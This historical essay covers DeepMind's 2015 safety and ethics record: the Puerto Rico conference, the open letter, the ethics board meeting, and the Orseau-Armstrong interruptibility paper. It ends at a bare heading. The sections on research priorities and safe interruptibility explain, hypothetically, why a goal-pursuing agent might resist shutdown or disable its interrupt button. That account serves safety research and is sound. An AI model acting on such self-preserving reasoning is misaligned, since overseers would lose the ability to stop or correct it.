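# DeepMind's safety and ethics posture in 2015, from the Puerto Rico conference to the founding of OpenAI

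## DeepMind at the start of 2015 and what it said in public

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind, an artificial intelligence laboratory in London, in 2010. Their aim was to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of intellectual tasks that people can do. Google bought the company in January 2014. In 2015 the three founders helped to organise the first large conference on AI safety and signed an open letter on AI research. The ethics board they had asked for at the sale met once that year. In December Elon Musk, an early investor in DeepMind, joined several others in founding a rival laboratory, OpenAI, partly so that Google would not build AGI alone.

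There are four kinds of evidence for how DeepMind's founders thought about the dangers of their work in 2015: their public statements, safety research published by some of the laboratory's researchers, later accounts of private events from participants and reporters, and emails among the people who started OpenAI that litigation made public. The founders' public statements are the easiest to date. They are harder to interpret, because the founders spoke as executives of a large company as well as scientists giving their own views.

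### Founders, money and the sale to Google

Hassabis had been a child chess prodigy and a video game designer before he took a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience, according to the participants' biographies in the Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI*. Legg had written his doctoral thesis in Switzerland on theoretical models of superintelligent machines. Suleyman ran the laboratory's applied side. Of the three, Legg had the most definite date in mind. TIME reports that in 2011 he put the chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2028 at 50%. He also regularly raised AGI and its risks with possible recruits to see how they reacted, because a lot of people "found that sort of thing completely bonkers".

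Few investors in 2010 were interested in AGI. The founders reached one, the venture capitalist Peter Thiel, through Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher and a leader of a community that worried about what advanced AI might do. Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to Thiel, according to *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times history based on interviews with more than 80 people. Thiel and his firm invested £1.4 million, most of the £2 million that the founders ended up raising, according to *DeepMind and Google*, an article in The Economist's sister magazine, 1843. Unlike Yudkowsky, Thiel was more worried about slow progress. He said in a 2009 talk that a robot uprising worried him less than the prospect that the Singularity, the point at which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence, would take too long to come.

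Musk invested in DeepMind because he was afraid of the technology. About two years after Thiel's investment, Hassabis met Musk at a conference of Thiel's fund and then had lunch with him at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Musk said he wanted to colonise Mars to escape dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied that the plan would work as long as superintelligent machines did not follow people there and destroy them. Musk had not thought of that, and he soon invested to be closer to the work. If Metz and colleagues have the conversation right, Hassabis was talking about machines wiping out humanity by about 2012. But he was talking to a possible investor, which makes the story weaker evidence that he believed what he said.

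Hassabis had always told his staff that DeepMind would stay independent, which he thought was the best protection against its technology becoming dangerous. Once the big technology companies began bidding for AI researchers, he decided he had to sell. Google and Facebook both wanted to buy the laboratory. Metz and colleagues report that the founders insisted that nobody use DeepMind's technology for military purposes and that an independent board of technologists and ethicists oversee its AGI technology. Facebook offered the founders more money but refused these conditions. Google bought the company for $650 million, according to the Times, or $600 million, according to 1843 magazine.

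Accounts of those conditions come from the founders and from reporters, with no published contract to check them against, and they differ on the ethics board's independence. Metz and colleagues, writing in 2023, describe the board as independent. Reporters writing nearer the time placed it within the company. 9to5Google quoted an MIT Technology Review profile from the year of the sale that described Hassabis as "setting up an ethics board inside Google". Business Insider's *The CEO of Google's £400 million AI startup is going to meet* (2015), a report of a talk by Hassabis, describes the condition as an internal ethics committee. An internal committee can have outside members, so the accounts may describe the same body, but they differ on how independent it was.

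The conference and the open letter of January 2015 came from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the physicist Max Tegmark and three others had started in the United States the year before. CIO's *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly* described it that month as a volunteer-run organisation working on existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Musk and the philosopher Nick Bostrom sat on its scientific advisory board, according to Gizmodo's *Prominent Scientists Sign Letter of Warning About AI Risks*. Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University, which studied existential risk until it closed in April 2024. In 2014 he had published *Superintelligence*, a book on how machines far more capable than people might escape human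 control. FHI sent several researchers to the conference, and some of them soon wrote papers with DeepMind researchers.

### The Puerto Rico conference

FLI held the conference in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015 and did not make it public until it was over. Tallinn, FLI and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a Cambridge institute he had co-founded, helped fund and organise it. The programme is in the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015).

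The scientific organising committee had eleven members. Three were Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman of DeepMind, and a fourth, Peter Norvig, was director of research at Google, which owned DeepMind. Four of eleven is a large share for one company. Eric Horvitz was from Microsoft, and the other six were academics. How much influence Google's four members had is less clear, since a separate team of seven served as local organisers, and members of a scientific committee can do anything from choosing the speakers to just lending their names.

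Hassabis spoke on the Sunday morning, in a session called "Creating human-level AI: how and when?", alongside Dileep George of the start-up Vicarious and Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University. The organisers had put off questions about ethics, and about whether machines would have goals, until the afternoon, so his slot was for discussing whether human-level AI was feasible and when it might arrive.

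The afternoon session was titled "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good had raised the possibility of an intelligence explosion. If a machine can improve its own design, each improvement will make it better at the next, and repeated improvements might take it far beyond human ability in a short time. Bostrom, Musk, Tallinn and the computer scientist Bart Selman gave the talks. Legg sat on the panel with Yudkowsky, the roboticist Murray Shanahan and the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge. The organisers had asked them to consider what outcomes were likely, whether people could contain such a system, and what could be done beforehand to make a good outcome more likely. Suleyman is in the group photograph, but the programme does not list him as a speaker or panellist.

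Ilya Sutskever, then a researcher at Google, also attended. He left to co-found OpenAI before the end of the year. Kent Walker, Google's general counsel, joined the Monday panel on law. Both were at the same hotel as DeepMind's founders and Musk, discussing the same subject.

There is no public record of what DeepMind's founders said in Puerto Rico, so any account of how worried they sounded relies on someone's memory. FLI admitted no journalists and promised that nobody's talks or statements would be shared outside the conference without their permission. It called this the Chatham House Rule, although that rule ordinarily lets listeners repeat what they heard if they don't identify the speaker. Most speakers later posted their talks. The programme links to slides for George, Mitchell, Bostrom, Selman and Tallinn, but not for Hassabis or Musk. Legg was a panellist and had no talk to post.

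### The open letter

On 11 January, six days after the conference ended, FLI published the open letter. Galef (2015), in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*, announced it for the institute, and CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice of the same day, counted over 70 signatories. (FLI's current page for the letter has a date in October 2015, which cannot be when it first came out.)

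The letter is short and mild. Its signatories say that AI is advancing steadily and that its effect on society will probably grow. They recommend more research on making AI robust and beneficial, and write that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do." They don't mention extinction, superintelligence or AGI, and refer to dangers only as "potential pitfalls".

The stronger material is in the list of research priorities that went with it, which Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, set out for the near term and again for the long term. Part of the near-term list concerns jobs, law and weapons. The technical part has four headings:

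- Verification: proving that a system has certain formal properties.
- Validity: making sure that a system which meets its formal requirements does not behave badly all the same.
- Security: preventing deliberate manipulation by outsiders.
- Control: keeping meaningful human control once the system is running.

The difference between verification and validity is easiest to see in a proof. A verification theorem states that if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the system's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. Even if the theorem is true, the system can do harm, either because φ is false in the real world or because ψ was the wrong requirement. Russell and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can empty its own container, it will satisfy the requirement by repeatedly dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again.

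"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" also raises the long-term problem of stopping a machine. A system that picks whichever actions best complete its task would naturally try to avoid being switched off, because that would leave the task undone, even if nobody gave it a wish to survive. The paper recommends research on "corrigible" systems, which do not resist shutdown or alteration, and further study of intelligence explosions. It argues that the probability of building human-level AI need only be non-negligible to justify spending money on this research, just as a small chance of fire justifies home insurance. It thanks Hassabis, among many others, for feedback, so he had probably read the passage on shutdown with some care.

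Signatories agreed that research on robust and beneficial AI was important and timely and that there were concrete directions to pursue, but they made no specific commitments. The letter contained no ban, promise of money or rule for how a laboratory should conduct itself. People who agreed about little else could sign it. Yudkowsky did, and so did Yann LeCun, the head of Facebook's AI laboratory, who has long dismissed fears of a machine takeover.

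All three founders signed the letter. The list of prominent signatories in the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) includes four more people from Google DeepMind: Laurent Orseau, Dominik Grewe, Trevor Back and Tom Schaul. At least seven people from DeepMind therefore signed, and there may have been more, since the page shows only a selection of over 8,000 signatories. AI Magazine printed the letter as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) and listed the earliest signatories in order of signing, with the founders sixth, seventh and eighth. There is little reason to doubt the names, because the Future of Life Institute (2016) describes checking every published signature by email, spam and duplicate filters, and human review, and CSER's notice listed the three founders among the signatories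 on the first day.

### What else the founders said in 2015

Their fullest joint statement of the year was an essay for Edge, a website that puts an annual question to scientists and writers. The 2015 question was what they thought about machines that think. In *General Purpose Learning Machines*, Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman (2015) wrote that they had long been "standing up for the idea" that AI safety and ethics deserved very serious thought. They rejected predictions that human-level AI might be just around the corner ("It's not") and wrote that the reality was "not so extreme" as the doomsday images in the media. They said the hard technical problems that remained would take "a generation of talented researchers" to solve, and that this delay would give the field time to come to grips with the safety and ethical questions.

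In June Suleyman spoke at a Bloomberg conference on AI. The source for his remarks is Business Insider's *Google*, which took the longest quotation from The Wall Street Journal. He said existential risk had "become a real distraction from the core ethics and safety issues" and had overshadowed the debate. He said AI would be a powerful tool "that we control and that we direct", with limits on its capabilities, like a washing machine or a tractor. He also spent several minutes on slides of impending natural disasters, as examples of what people should worry about instead. When somebody asked who sat on the ethics board, he said only that the company would make that public in due course.

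The next open letter came at the end of July. Unlike January's, it called for a specific policy, a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence experts call for ban* (2015), Hassabis signed with 21 of his laboratory's engineers, developers and researchers, whom the campaign does not name. Portside's *Autonomous Weapons*, which reprints the letter with a partial list of leading signatories, confirms Hassabis's signature but does not list Legg or Suleyman, so whether they signed in 2015 is unconfirmed. Suleyman later joined Hassabis in signing a 2017 letter about such weapons, as the Future of Life Institute (2017) reported, and all three founders signed a pledge against them the following year, according to The Next Web (2018).

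On 4 November Hassabis gave a public talk at the British Museum. He announced that the heads of big technology firms would meet at New York University in January to discuss the ethics of AI. He said that anyone with "something this powerful" needed to consider its ethics, though human-level machine intelligence was at least a few more decades away. One listener said that Hassabis had "taken the Yankee dollar" and hoped that DeepMind would not kill everybody. Hassabis answered by citing the conditions of the sale and said he would not allow military use of the technology. He said he had spoken with Stephen Hawking, who had warned that AI could end the human race, and thought Hawking was "quite reassured" about DeepMind's approach. He added that most of the people worrying were "not in the AI field".

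### One view or several

The charge of inconsistency rests mainly on Suleyman. In January he was on the committee of a conference that included an afternoon on the intelligence explosion, and he signed a letter whose accompanying document discusses machines that resist being switched off. Five months later he called existential risk a distraction. His comparison to a washing machine is more telling, because a washing machine has no reason to keep itself running, while Russell and colleagues argue that a capable system pursuing a goal might have one. Unless Suleyman meant only the systems that existed in 2015, he and they disagree about the technology, which a change of audience does not explain.

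Still, a close reading resolves much of the apparent conflict. The letter Suleyman signed never mentions extinction. In June he complained that the public debate had room for only one subject, and he contrasted existential risk with "core ethics and safety issues", so he was not dismissing safety. The Edge essay, published under all three founders' names, already combines impatience with doomsday talk and insistence on safety work. Suleyman even reused one of its jokes at Bloomberg, Norvig's line that people had gone from lamenting AI's failure to lamenting its success. Hassabis expressed both views in one evening at the museum. On this reading, the founders held that the risk was real but distant, and they stressed safety research to researchers and the distance of the risk to businesspeople and the public.

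This fits Hassabis and the joint essay fairly well, with one exception. His remark that most of the worriers were outside the field is hard to reconcile with the January letter, where the five signatories listed before him are prominent AI researchers. The first of them, Stuart Russell, had lectured in Puerto Rico on the long-term future of AI and co-wrote the passage on shutdown, which weakens the possible reply that the five had endorsed a warning about "pitfalls" and not about doom.

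The word "distant" is the weakest part of the shared view. In 2011 Legg gave even odds of human-level AI by 2028, which was thirteen years away when he signed an essay that put the timescale at a generation. If he still held to that estimate, the public date was later than his own best guess. The two don't quite contradict each other, because his estimate also left even odds of a later date, and an essay by three people will contain compromises. MIT Technology Review took the ethics board as a sign that Hassabis expected swift progress. The founders most likely agreed that safety mattered and that there was time to work on it, but differed over how much time there was and whether the worst outcomes deserved public discussion at all.

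This record is limited evidence of how DeepMind behaved. It shows that by January 2015 the founders knew the main arguments about losing control of advanced AI, so none of them could later plead ignorance. It also contains promises that can be checked against later events. It cannot show how many people at DeepMind worked on safety, what powers the ethics board had, or whether anyone ever slowed a project down out of caution. The founders had equally good commercial reasons to sound responsible and to sound reassuring, and signing a letter required almost no sacrifice. If the Times account is right, they gave up money by turning down Facebook's larger payout, which is stronger evidence of their sincerity in 2014 than any signature is of their sincerity in 2015.

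The promise on weapons has been tested the longest. Russell, one of the July letter's main authors, told Communications of the ACM (2015) that it committed signatories only to urging a ban, and that a person could in theory sign it and keep developing AI weapons without moral inconsistency. Hassabis had gone further than the letter, since he had a pledge from Google and repeated it to the audience at the British Museum. Ten years later, according to TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, the pledge was gone, and Google was selling services that included DeepMind's AI to the militaries of the United States and Israel.

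## Research ties with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute

*Safely Interruptible Agents*, published in June 2016 by Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of FHI, was the first joint paper from the two groups. It showed how to build certain learning machines so that they do not learn to resist their operators' attempts to stop them. Research is stronger evidence of ties than a signature, because it takes months to produce. The record for 2015 itself is thinner, and most of it concerns people who attended the same events.

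### Contacts up to the end of 2015

Hassabis had contact with FHI before Google bought DeepMind. He gave a talk at the institute's first conference devoted to AI in January 2011, when his company was new, according to *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), a history by one of the institute's longest-serving researchers. Attendees received an early manuscript of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, so Hassabis probably had the chance to read its argument more than three years before publication. FHI hired Armstrong as a technical AI safety researcher later that year and Daniel Dewey in 2012. *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (Ough, 2025) lists Hassabis among the visitors to FHI's office by the mid-2010s but gives no date.

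Both groups attended the Puerto Rico conference in January 2015. The Future of Life Institute's list of participants includes Bostrom, Armstrong, Dewey, Anders Sandberg and Toby Ord from FHI. Ord also attended the ethics board's meeting that August. Orseau was at the conference four months after joining DeepMind from a post at AgroParisTech, a French university. He and Armstrong were therefore at the same small conference some seventeen months before their 2016 paper appeared. Owain Evans, who later took part in FHI's seminars with DeepMind, attended as a doctoral student at MIT. He joined FHI later in 2015, according to the *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute*, an online chronology. Dewey also co-wrote the research priorities on which Hassabis gave feedback.

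None of this was joint research. In 2015 Armstrong published a paper on how to keep AI systems open to correction, but none of his three co-authors came from DeepMind.

Records of regular meetings begin only in 2016. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Annual Review 2016* describes weekly meetings and monthly seminars on technical AI safety, which alternated between Oxford and London. At the most recent seminar at the time, Orseau presented his work on models of agents, and Evans led a discussion of a paper from Stuart Russell's group. A later update from the institute reports that the monthly seminars continued.

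The review gives no start date for any of this. It says that FHI "strengthened" the collaboration during 2016, which suggests that some collaboration already existed, though it could have been a series of seminars or just a draft paper. FHI's September 2016 web page on the collaboration gives no start date either. The lack of a 2015 record is weak evidence that the meetings had not begun, because FHI seems to have published no annual reports between 2011 and 2015.

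FHI's collaboration with the insurer Amlin is much better documented. FHI announced it in May 2013, and Amlin paid £0.9 million over about three years. Sandberg divides FHI's income up to 2016 among an Oxford research school, Amlin and private donors, and does not mention DeepMind. The large grants of 2015 came from FLI and the European Research Council. On this evidence, DeepMind contributed its researchers' time rather than money.

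### The problem and the definition

The joint paper concerns reinforcement learning, in which a program, called the agent, tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and gradually settles on a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that it estimates will yield the most reward. Suppose an operator sometimes presses a button to stop a robot, and each stop reduces the robot's reward. If the learning process treats stops as part of the robot's surroundings, the robot will learn to avoid them just as it learns to avoid walls, which it could do by disabling the button. If stops increase its reward, it will learn to bring them about. Deleting the interrupted episodes from the training data does not solve the problem, because the deletion can also bias what the robot learns.

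Armstrong had earlier proposed paying the agent a compensating reward whenever someone interrupted it. Orseau and Armstrong instead treat an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's own policy, so that it is no longer part of the environment or the task. Their scheme has three parts:

- I(h), a number from 0 to 1, determines whether the agent's history so far, h, calls for an interruption. A signal from the operator's remote control might set it to 1.
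- π_INT is the policy that the agent follows during an interruption, such as standing still.
- θ, also between 0 and 1, limits how often a called-for interruption takes effect.

If π is the agent's ordinary policy, it takes action a with probability

θ · I(h) · π_INT(a | h) + (1 − θ · I(h)) · π(a | h).

If interruptions always worked, the agent might never find out what lay beyond them and so might never learn the best policy. θ, the chance that an interruption works, therefore starts below 1 and rises towards it, so the button must sometimes fail, especially early on. Under one of the paper's schedules, the chance of failure in a given situation can be as high as 1/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has been there, which gives 10% at the hundredth visit and 1% at the ten-thousandth.

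The definition of safe interruptibility compares two futures for an agent that has already been interrupted many times. In one, the agent keeps its own policy and is never interrupted again. In the other, it switches to the best possible policy for an agent that will never be interrupted. A policy is safely interruptible if, for any choice of when to interrupt (I) and how the agent behaves while interrupted (π_INT), some sequence of interruption probabilities (θ) rising to 1 makes the gap in expected reward between the two futures shrink to zero. A weaker version requires only that the average gap shrink to zero. In the long run, the agent therefore acts as though no one will interrupt it again, however often people have done so.

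### Why Q-learning passes and Sarsa fails

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard reinforcement learning algorithms. Both keep a table of estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward to expect after taking action a in state s. When the agent moves from s to a new state s′ and receives reward r, both algorithms shift the old estimate part of the way towards a target. They differ only in the target:

- Q-learning uses r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum is over all the actions a′ available in the new state.
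- Sarsa uses r + γ · Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next.

The discount factor γ, which is less than 1, gives later rewards less weight. Sarsa updates its estimates using the actions the agent actually takes, including forced stops. Q-learning instead uses the best available action, whether or not the agent was able to take it.

A simplified version of the paper's warehouse robot example, with illustrative numbers, shows the difference between Sarsa and Q-learning. The robot can sort boxes indoors for a reward of 0.6, or go outside, where carrying in a box earns 1. Half the time it rains, and the operator stops the robot outdoors, so it earns 0. For a single decision, ignoring γ, Sarsa values going out at the average of what happens there, ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5. This is less than 0.6, so the robot learns to stay indoors, where nobody stops it. Q-learning values going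 out at 1, because carrying a box is the best action available there, so the robot goes out.

This lowers the Q-learning robot's reward, since it actually earns 0.5 on average outside and would have earned more indoors. Orseau and Armstrong prove that the policy that collects the most reward given the interruptions is not necessarily safely interruptible, so a robot that avoids its button may be doing what its training rewards.

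They then prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain assumptions and that ordinary Sarsa is not. A small change, which produces an algorithm called Safe-Sarsa, fixes this. When an interruption forces an action on the agent, Safe-Sarsa updates its table with an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the forced action. In the example, the robot would count the box it was about to carry, and its estimate for going out would rise to 1, apart from the effect of occasional random exploration.

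### What the proofs leave open

The proofs for both algorithms assume a world with finitely many states, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. They also require the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often. "Safely Interruptible Agents" suggests using safe interruptibility to take control of a robot whose misbehaviour "may lead to irreversible consequences", but irreversible consequences violate the assumption that the agent can always return to an earlier state. The guarantee also holds only in the limit, so it gives no assurance about an agent's behaviour after any particular amount of training.

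"Safely Interruptible Agents" also assumes that the operator has given the agent a correct reward function. Its method is meant to keep interruptions from distorting a good goal. An agent with a bad goal could be safely interruptible and still pursue that goal whenever nobody was stopping it.

A more capable agent could work out that a button exists, and plan around it, before anyone had ever pressed it. The paper discusses this worry, citing *Superintelligence* among other works, and proves that the weaker form of safe interruptibility is possible even for an idealised agent that learns to behave optimally in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. No computer could run this agent, but it is a counterexample to the claim that a sufficiently intelligent agent must resist shutdown. Capable agents might still interfere with the button by default. A planner that includes future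 interruptions in its forecast of reward has the same reason as the Sarsa robot to avoid them. Even a planner that ignores them has no reason to protect the button, and might break it while doing something else.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, with which Armstrong was also affiliated, announced the paper on 1 June 2016. MIRI called interruptibility an attempt to formalise "one piece" of corrigibility. It said a fully corrigible agent would also help its operators to maintain, improve or replace it.

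Orseau and Armstrong left three questions for later work. The first was whether θ could rise to 1 faster without losing the guarantees, so that the button would fail less often. The second was how to handle scheduled interruptions, such as one every night at 2 a.m., where the agent should take the interruption into account and put its work in order beforehand. The third was whether their approach extends to policy-search algorithms, which adjust the policy directly and need no table of values. This question still matters for current models because reinforcement learning from human feedback usually relies on policy search and, according to Ough, underlies every major large language model.

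### DeepMind's safety researchers and its priorities

Orseau was among the first people at DeepMind to publish on technical safety, and he had worked on the subject before he joined. In 2011, three years earlier, he and Mark Ring had written about how an agent's shortcuts to reward can defeat any reward function. His biography for the Puerto Rico conference gives his goal as "a practical theory of artificial general intelligence" and does not mention safety. Jan Leike came to DeepMind from FHI, which had hired him in 2016 to work on machine learning, and he remained an FHI research associate after the move. By the end of 2016, DeepMind was recruiting from the institute as well as meeting with it.

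The joint paper shows that DeepMind let a researcher work with an outsider on how to stop a machine and publish the result. The founders Hassabis and Legg both promoted the paper by pinning tweets about it, and more than 100 media articles mentioned it, according to a summer update from the Future of Humanity Institute (2016). The paper's subject came directly from the research priorities published with the open letter, so at least one of DeepMind's signatories, Orseau, had done some of the research that the letter recommended.

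This was still a small commitment. The paper has one author from DeepMind, contains no experiments and required no change to any of the company's systems. DeepMind's best-known program in 2015 played Atari games using a form of Q-learning, the algorithm that needed no modification. The proof did not strictly cover that program, which estimated values with a neural network instead of a table. The paper's publication does not show how many people at DeepMind worked on safety, or whether anyone building the company's other agents used the result.

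In an announcement by the Future of Humanity Institute (2016), Orseau called the collaboration "one of the first steps toward AI Safety research". He may have meant DeepMind's first steps, which would imply that the laboratory had done little technical safety work in 2015, or he may have meant the partnership's or the whole field's. Armstrong said in the Oxford Martin School's *Researchers collaborate with Google DeepMind on artificial intelligence safety* (2016) that DeepMind "remains at the cutting edge of this important subfield". If, as he also said, the wider machine learning community had relatively little awareness of safety problems, DeepMind could have led the subfield with only a handful of researchers.

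Both men were promoting their own paper, and FHI stood to gain from a partner like DeepMind. Sandberg recalls that FHI researchers began publishing at AI conferences partly because practitioners doubted that AI safety involved any real science. Having a co-author from a leading AI laboratory helped to counter that doubt.

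## The ethics board and its meeting at SpaceX

In 2015 the public knew little about DeepMind's ethics board except that it existed. Google did not confirm the board's existence when it announced its purchase of DeepMind. People learned of the board from a leak to the news site The Information, according to a January 2017 Guardian article that a blogger reposted as *Deep Mind* (2018). Senior people at DeepMind later confirmed that the board existed and cited it as a sign that the company was leading on ethics.

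Suleyman faced questions about the board after his Bloomberg talk in June 2015. Mizroch (2015) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *Google on Artificial-Intelligence Panic* that Suleyman would not discuss who the members were, how they were chosen, how the board would operate or what powers it would have. When someone asked why Google kept the membership secret, he answered, "That's what I said to Larry", referring to Larry Page, Google's co-founder and chief executive, and added that he completely agreed. He also said, "Fundamentally we remain a corporation."

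If he was telling the truth, he wanted to publish the names and Page did not. He had a reason to blame Page, since the question made him look secretive. But inventing that excuse would have been risky, because he was talking to reporters about the head of his own company.

Google had been more open about another panel, the advisory council it set up in 2014 on Europe's "right to be forgotten", which lets people ask search engines to remove results about them. Google made the council public and opened its meetings to outsiders, though the council was hardly independent, since Google's chairman, Eric Schmidt, and its chief legal officer led it. For AI, Suleyman said Google was assembling academics, policy researchers, economists, philosophers and lawyers, but only three or four of them were working on ethics so far. DeepMind then had about 140 researchers.

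Suleyman had promised to name the board's members. In December 2016 he still would not, though he said he wanted to, according to Nature World News (2016). A month later the Guardian reported that DeepMind would not say whether the board had officially met, although it had met once by then.

### The meeting of 14 August 2015

The main accounts of that meeting appeared eight or more years later and rely on different people. Metz and colleagues give the date and most of the detail, citing three unnamed people "familiar with the meeting", which could include people who only heard about it. Isaacson (2023) describes the meeting in a few sentences in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, an extract from his biography of Musk. He interviewed Musk and quotes Hassabis on other matters, but does not say who told him about the meeting. Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026),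 a history of DeepMind, draws on long interviews with Hassabis. Neither Metz and colleagues nor Isaacson cites an interview with any of the Google executives about the meeting.

Isaacson puts events in a different order. In his account, Musk lost faith in the board, which Isaacson calls a "safety council", then began hosting dinners about how to counter Google, and then met President Barack Obama in May 2015 to suggest regulating AI. That would put the board's meeting in May at the latest. August is more likely, because Metz and colleagues give an exact day, while Isaacson gives no date and was condensing several years into a few paragraphs. The order matters because Isaacson presents the board's failure as the reason Musk began looking for ways to counter Google. If the board met in August, Musk was already looking by then. He had met Obama in May, and that same month Sam Altman, who ran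 a start-up incubator, had proposed a new AI laboratory to him.

Musk hosted the meeting in a conference room just outside his office at SpaceX, with a window onto the rocket factory. He no longer had a stake in DeepMind, since Google had bought the whole company. Page, his co-founder Sergey Brin, and Schmidt attended from Google. Reid Hoffman, a technology investor who had worked with Musk at PayPal, also came, as did Toby Ord, the FHI philosopher. Isaacson's shorter list of Page, Hassabis, Schmidt, Hoffman and "a few others" is consistent with this. Metz and colleagues refer to "the DeepMind founders" without naming them, so Legg was probably there. It is less clear who was a board member and who was a guest, although Isaacson calls Musk a member.

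The founders told the meeting that they were pushing ahead with their work and knew the technology carried serious risks. Suleyman gave a presentation called "The Pitchforkers Are Coming", about how the public might turn on Google. He said AI could greatly increase disinformation. He also expected it to replace countless jobs in the coming years, and thought people would accuse Google of stealing their livelihoods. He proposed that Google give up part of its fortune to support people who lost their jobs to AI, through a universal basic income, a regular payment that people receive whether or not they have a job.

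Musk agreed with him. Schmidt said the worries were completely overblown, and Page sided with Schmidt, arguing that AI would create more jobs than it took away. As far as anyone has reported, the argument ended there. Neither Metz and colleagues nor Isaacson mentions a vote, a rule for DeepMind to follow or a project that the board examined.

This record is odd for a board that was supposed to oversee AGI. The Times gives one sentence to the founders' report on their own work, which the board presumably existed to hear, and the only dispute anyone has described was about jobs. The sources may partly explain this. Metz and colleagues quote Suleyman by name elsewhere in their article, so he could be one of the three sources, which would explain why his talk is the best-documented part of the day.

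The talk is still better evidence that Suleyman meant what he said about ethics than any of his public remarks that year. In June he had complained to a business audience that existential risk was crowding out "core ethics and safety issues". In August he raised issues of that kind in private with the men who controlled his company, and asked them to give away money. He was also much less reassuring about AI than he had been in June, when he described it as a tool like a washing machine. He now warned that it would provoke an angry public backlash.

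### Why the board never met again

Metz and colleagues agree with Isaacson that the board never met again. A quarrel between Musk, who hosted the meeting, and Page, the board's most powerful member, was part of the trouble, but it does not explain why Google never held a meeting without Musk. The two had been friends for more than a decade when they quarrelled about AI at Musk's birthday party, and they soon stopped speaking. Metz and colleagues place the quarrel about a month before the meeting, while Isaacson dates it to 2013. If Isaacson is right, Page agreed to put Musk on the board after the quarrel, so it cannot have made working together impossible.

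The people at the meeting also had incompatible ideas about who should control AGI. Hassabis wanted to bring the best researchers into one team. *Book review*, a review of Mallaby's book on the forum LessWrong, quotes Mallaby as writing that Hassabis thought a "singleton", a single project with no serious rivals, offered the best chance of safe AI. Putting the most powerful critics on an oversight board makes sense under that plan, because it gives them a reason not to start their own projects.

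Musk objected to the plan itself, at least with Google in charge of it. When he heard in late 2013 that Google was about to buy DeepMind, he and the investor Luke Nosek tried to raise money to stop the sale. During a party in Los Angeles, they talked to Hassabis over Skype for an hour from an upstairs closet. According to Isaacson, Musk said that Page should not control the future of AI. He and Altman later concluded that many competing AI systems that checked one another would be safer than a few under corporate control. A board supervising one laboratory would not satisfy someone with that view, even if it did its job well.

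Musk's side blamed Google, believing the company was unwilling to accept any real limit on what it could do. According to Isaacson, Musk concluded that the board was a sham, though he used a cruder word. Google's secrecy fits this explanation, as do Schmidt's and Page's replies to Suleyman.

In 2019, the magazine *1843* reported that Google and DeepMind had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement the year before the acquisition. Senior London barristers drew up the agreement, which gave an Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever it might be created. The magazine's source, a person familiar with the transaction, considered the agreement solid legal backing for DeepMind rather than a mere gesture. DeepMind would not answer detailed questions about it.

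Even if that description is accurate, Google had signed away control of AGI, which did not exist. Until somebody built it, the board may have had no decisions to make, and Google could probably neglect the board without breaking the agreement. Google may have accepted a strict limit that would apply only in the distant future, so the description of the contract and Musk's complaint can both be right.

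The members also had competing interests. The founders and the three Google executives were overseeing their own company. Brin was an investor in Tesla, Musk's car company. Musk had tried to stop Google from acquiring DeepMind, and Mallaby writes that he was still bitter about it a year later. The founders had asked for a board of technologists and ethicists, but of the people known to have attended, Ord was the only ethicist, and the rest were technology executives or investors.

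When OpenAI was founded in December, Musk and Hoffman were among its backers, which Hassabis took as a betrayal. In the passage that *Book review* quotes, Mallaby writes that the two men accepted an invitation given in good faith, listened to DeepMind's plans, and then "used what they had heard to double-cross ...". Mallaby is describing Hassabis's grievance in his own words, and a decade of competing with OpenAI may have made that grievance stronger.

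The accusation is too strong if it means that Musk got the idea for a rival at the meeting, because Altman had suggested one to him in May. Hassabis also had fair warning of Musk's views from the Skype call. At SpaceX, Musk and Hoffman could have learned how fast DeepMind was moving and how little Page and Schmidt worried about the consequences, both of which would have strengthened the case for a competitor. A narrower complaint, that Musk hosted a confidential briefing from one laboratory after receiving a proposal to start another, is harder to answer. If he kept the proposal to himself, DeepMind's founders were entitled to feel deceived.

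OpenAI's founding also gave Google a good reason not to reconvene the same people, since it would have been briefing two of a competitor's backers. But Google could have appointed other outsiders in their place at any time, and the most plausible explanation for why it didn't is that it was reluctant to be bound.

### One board or two

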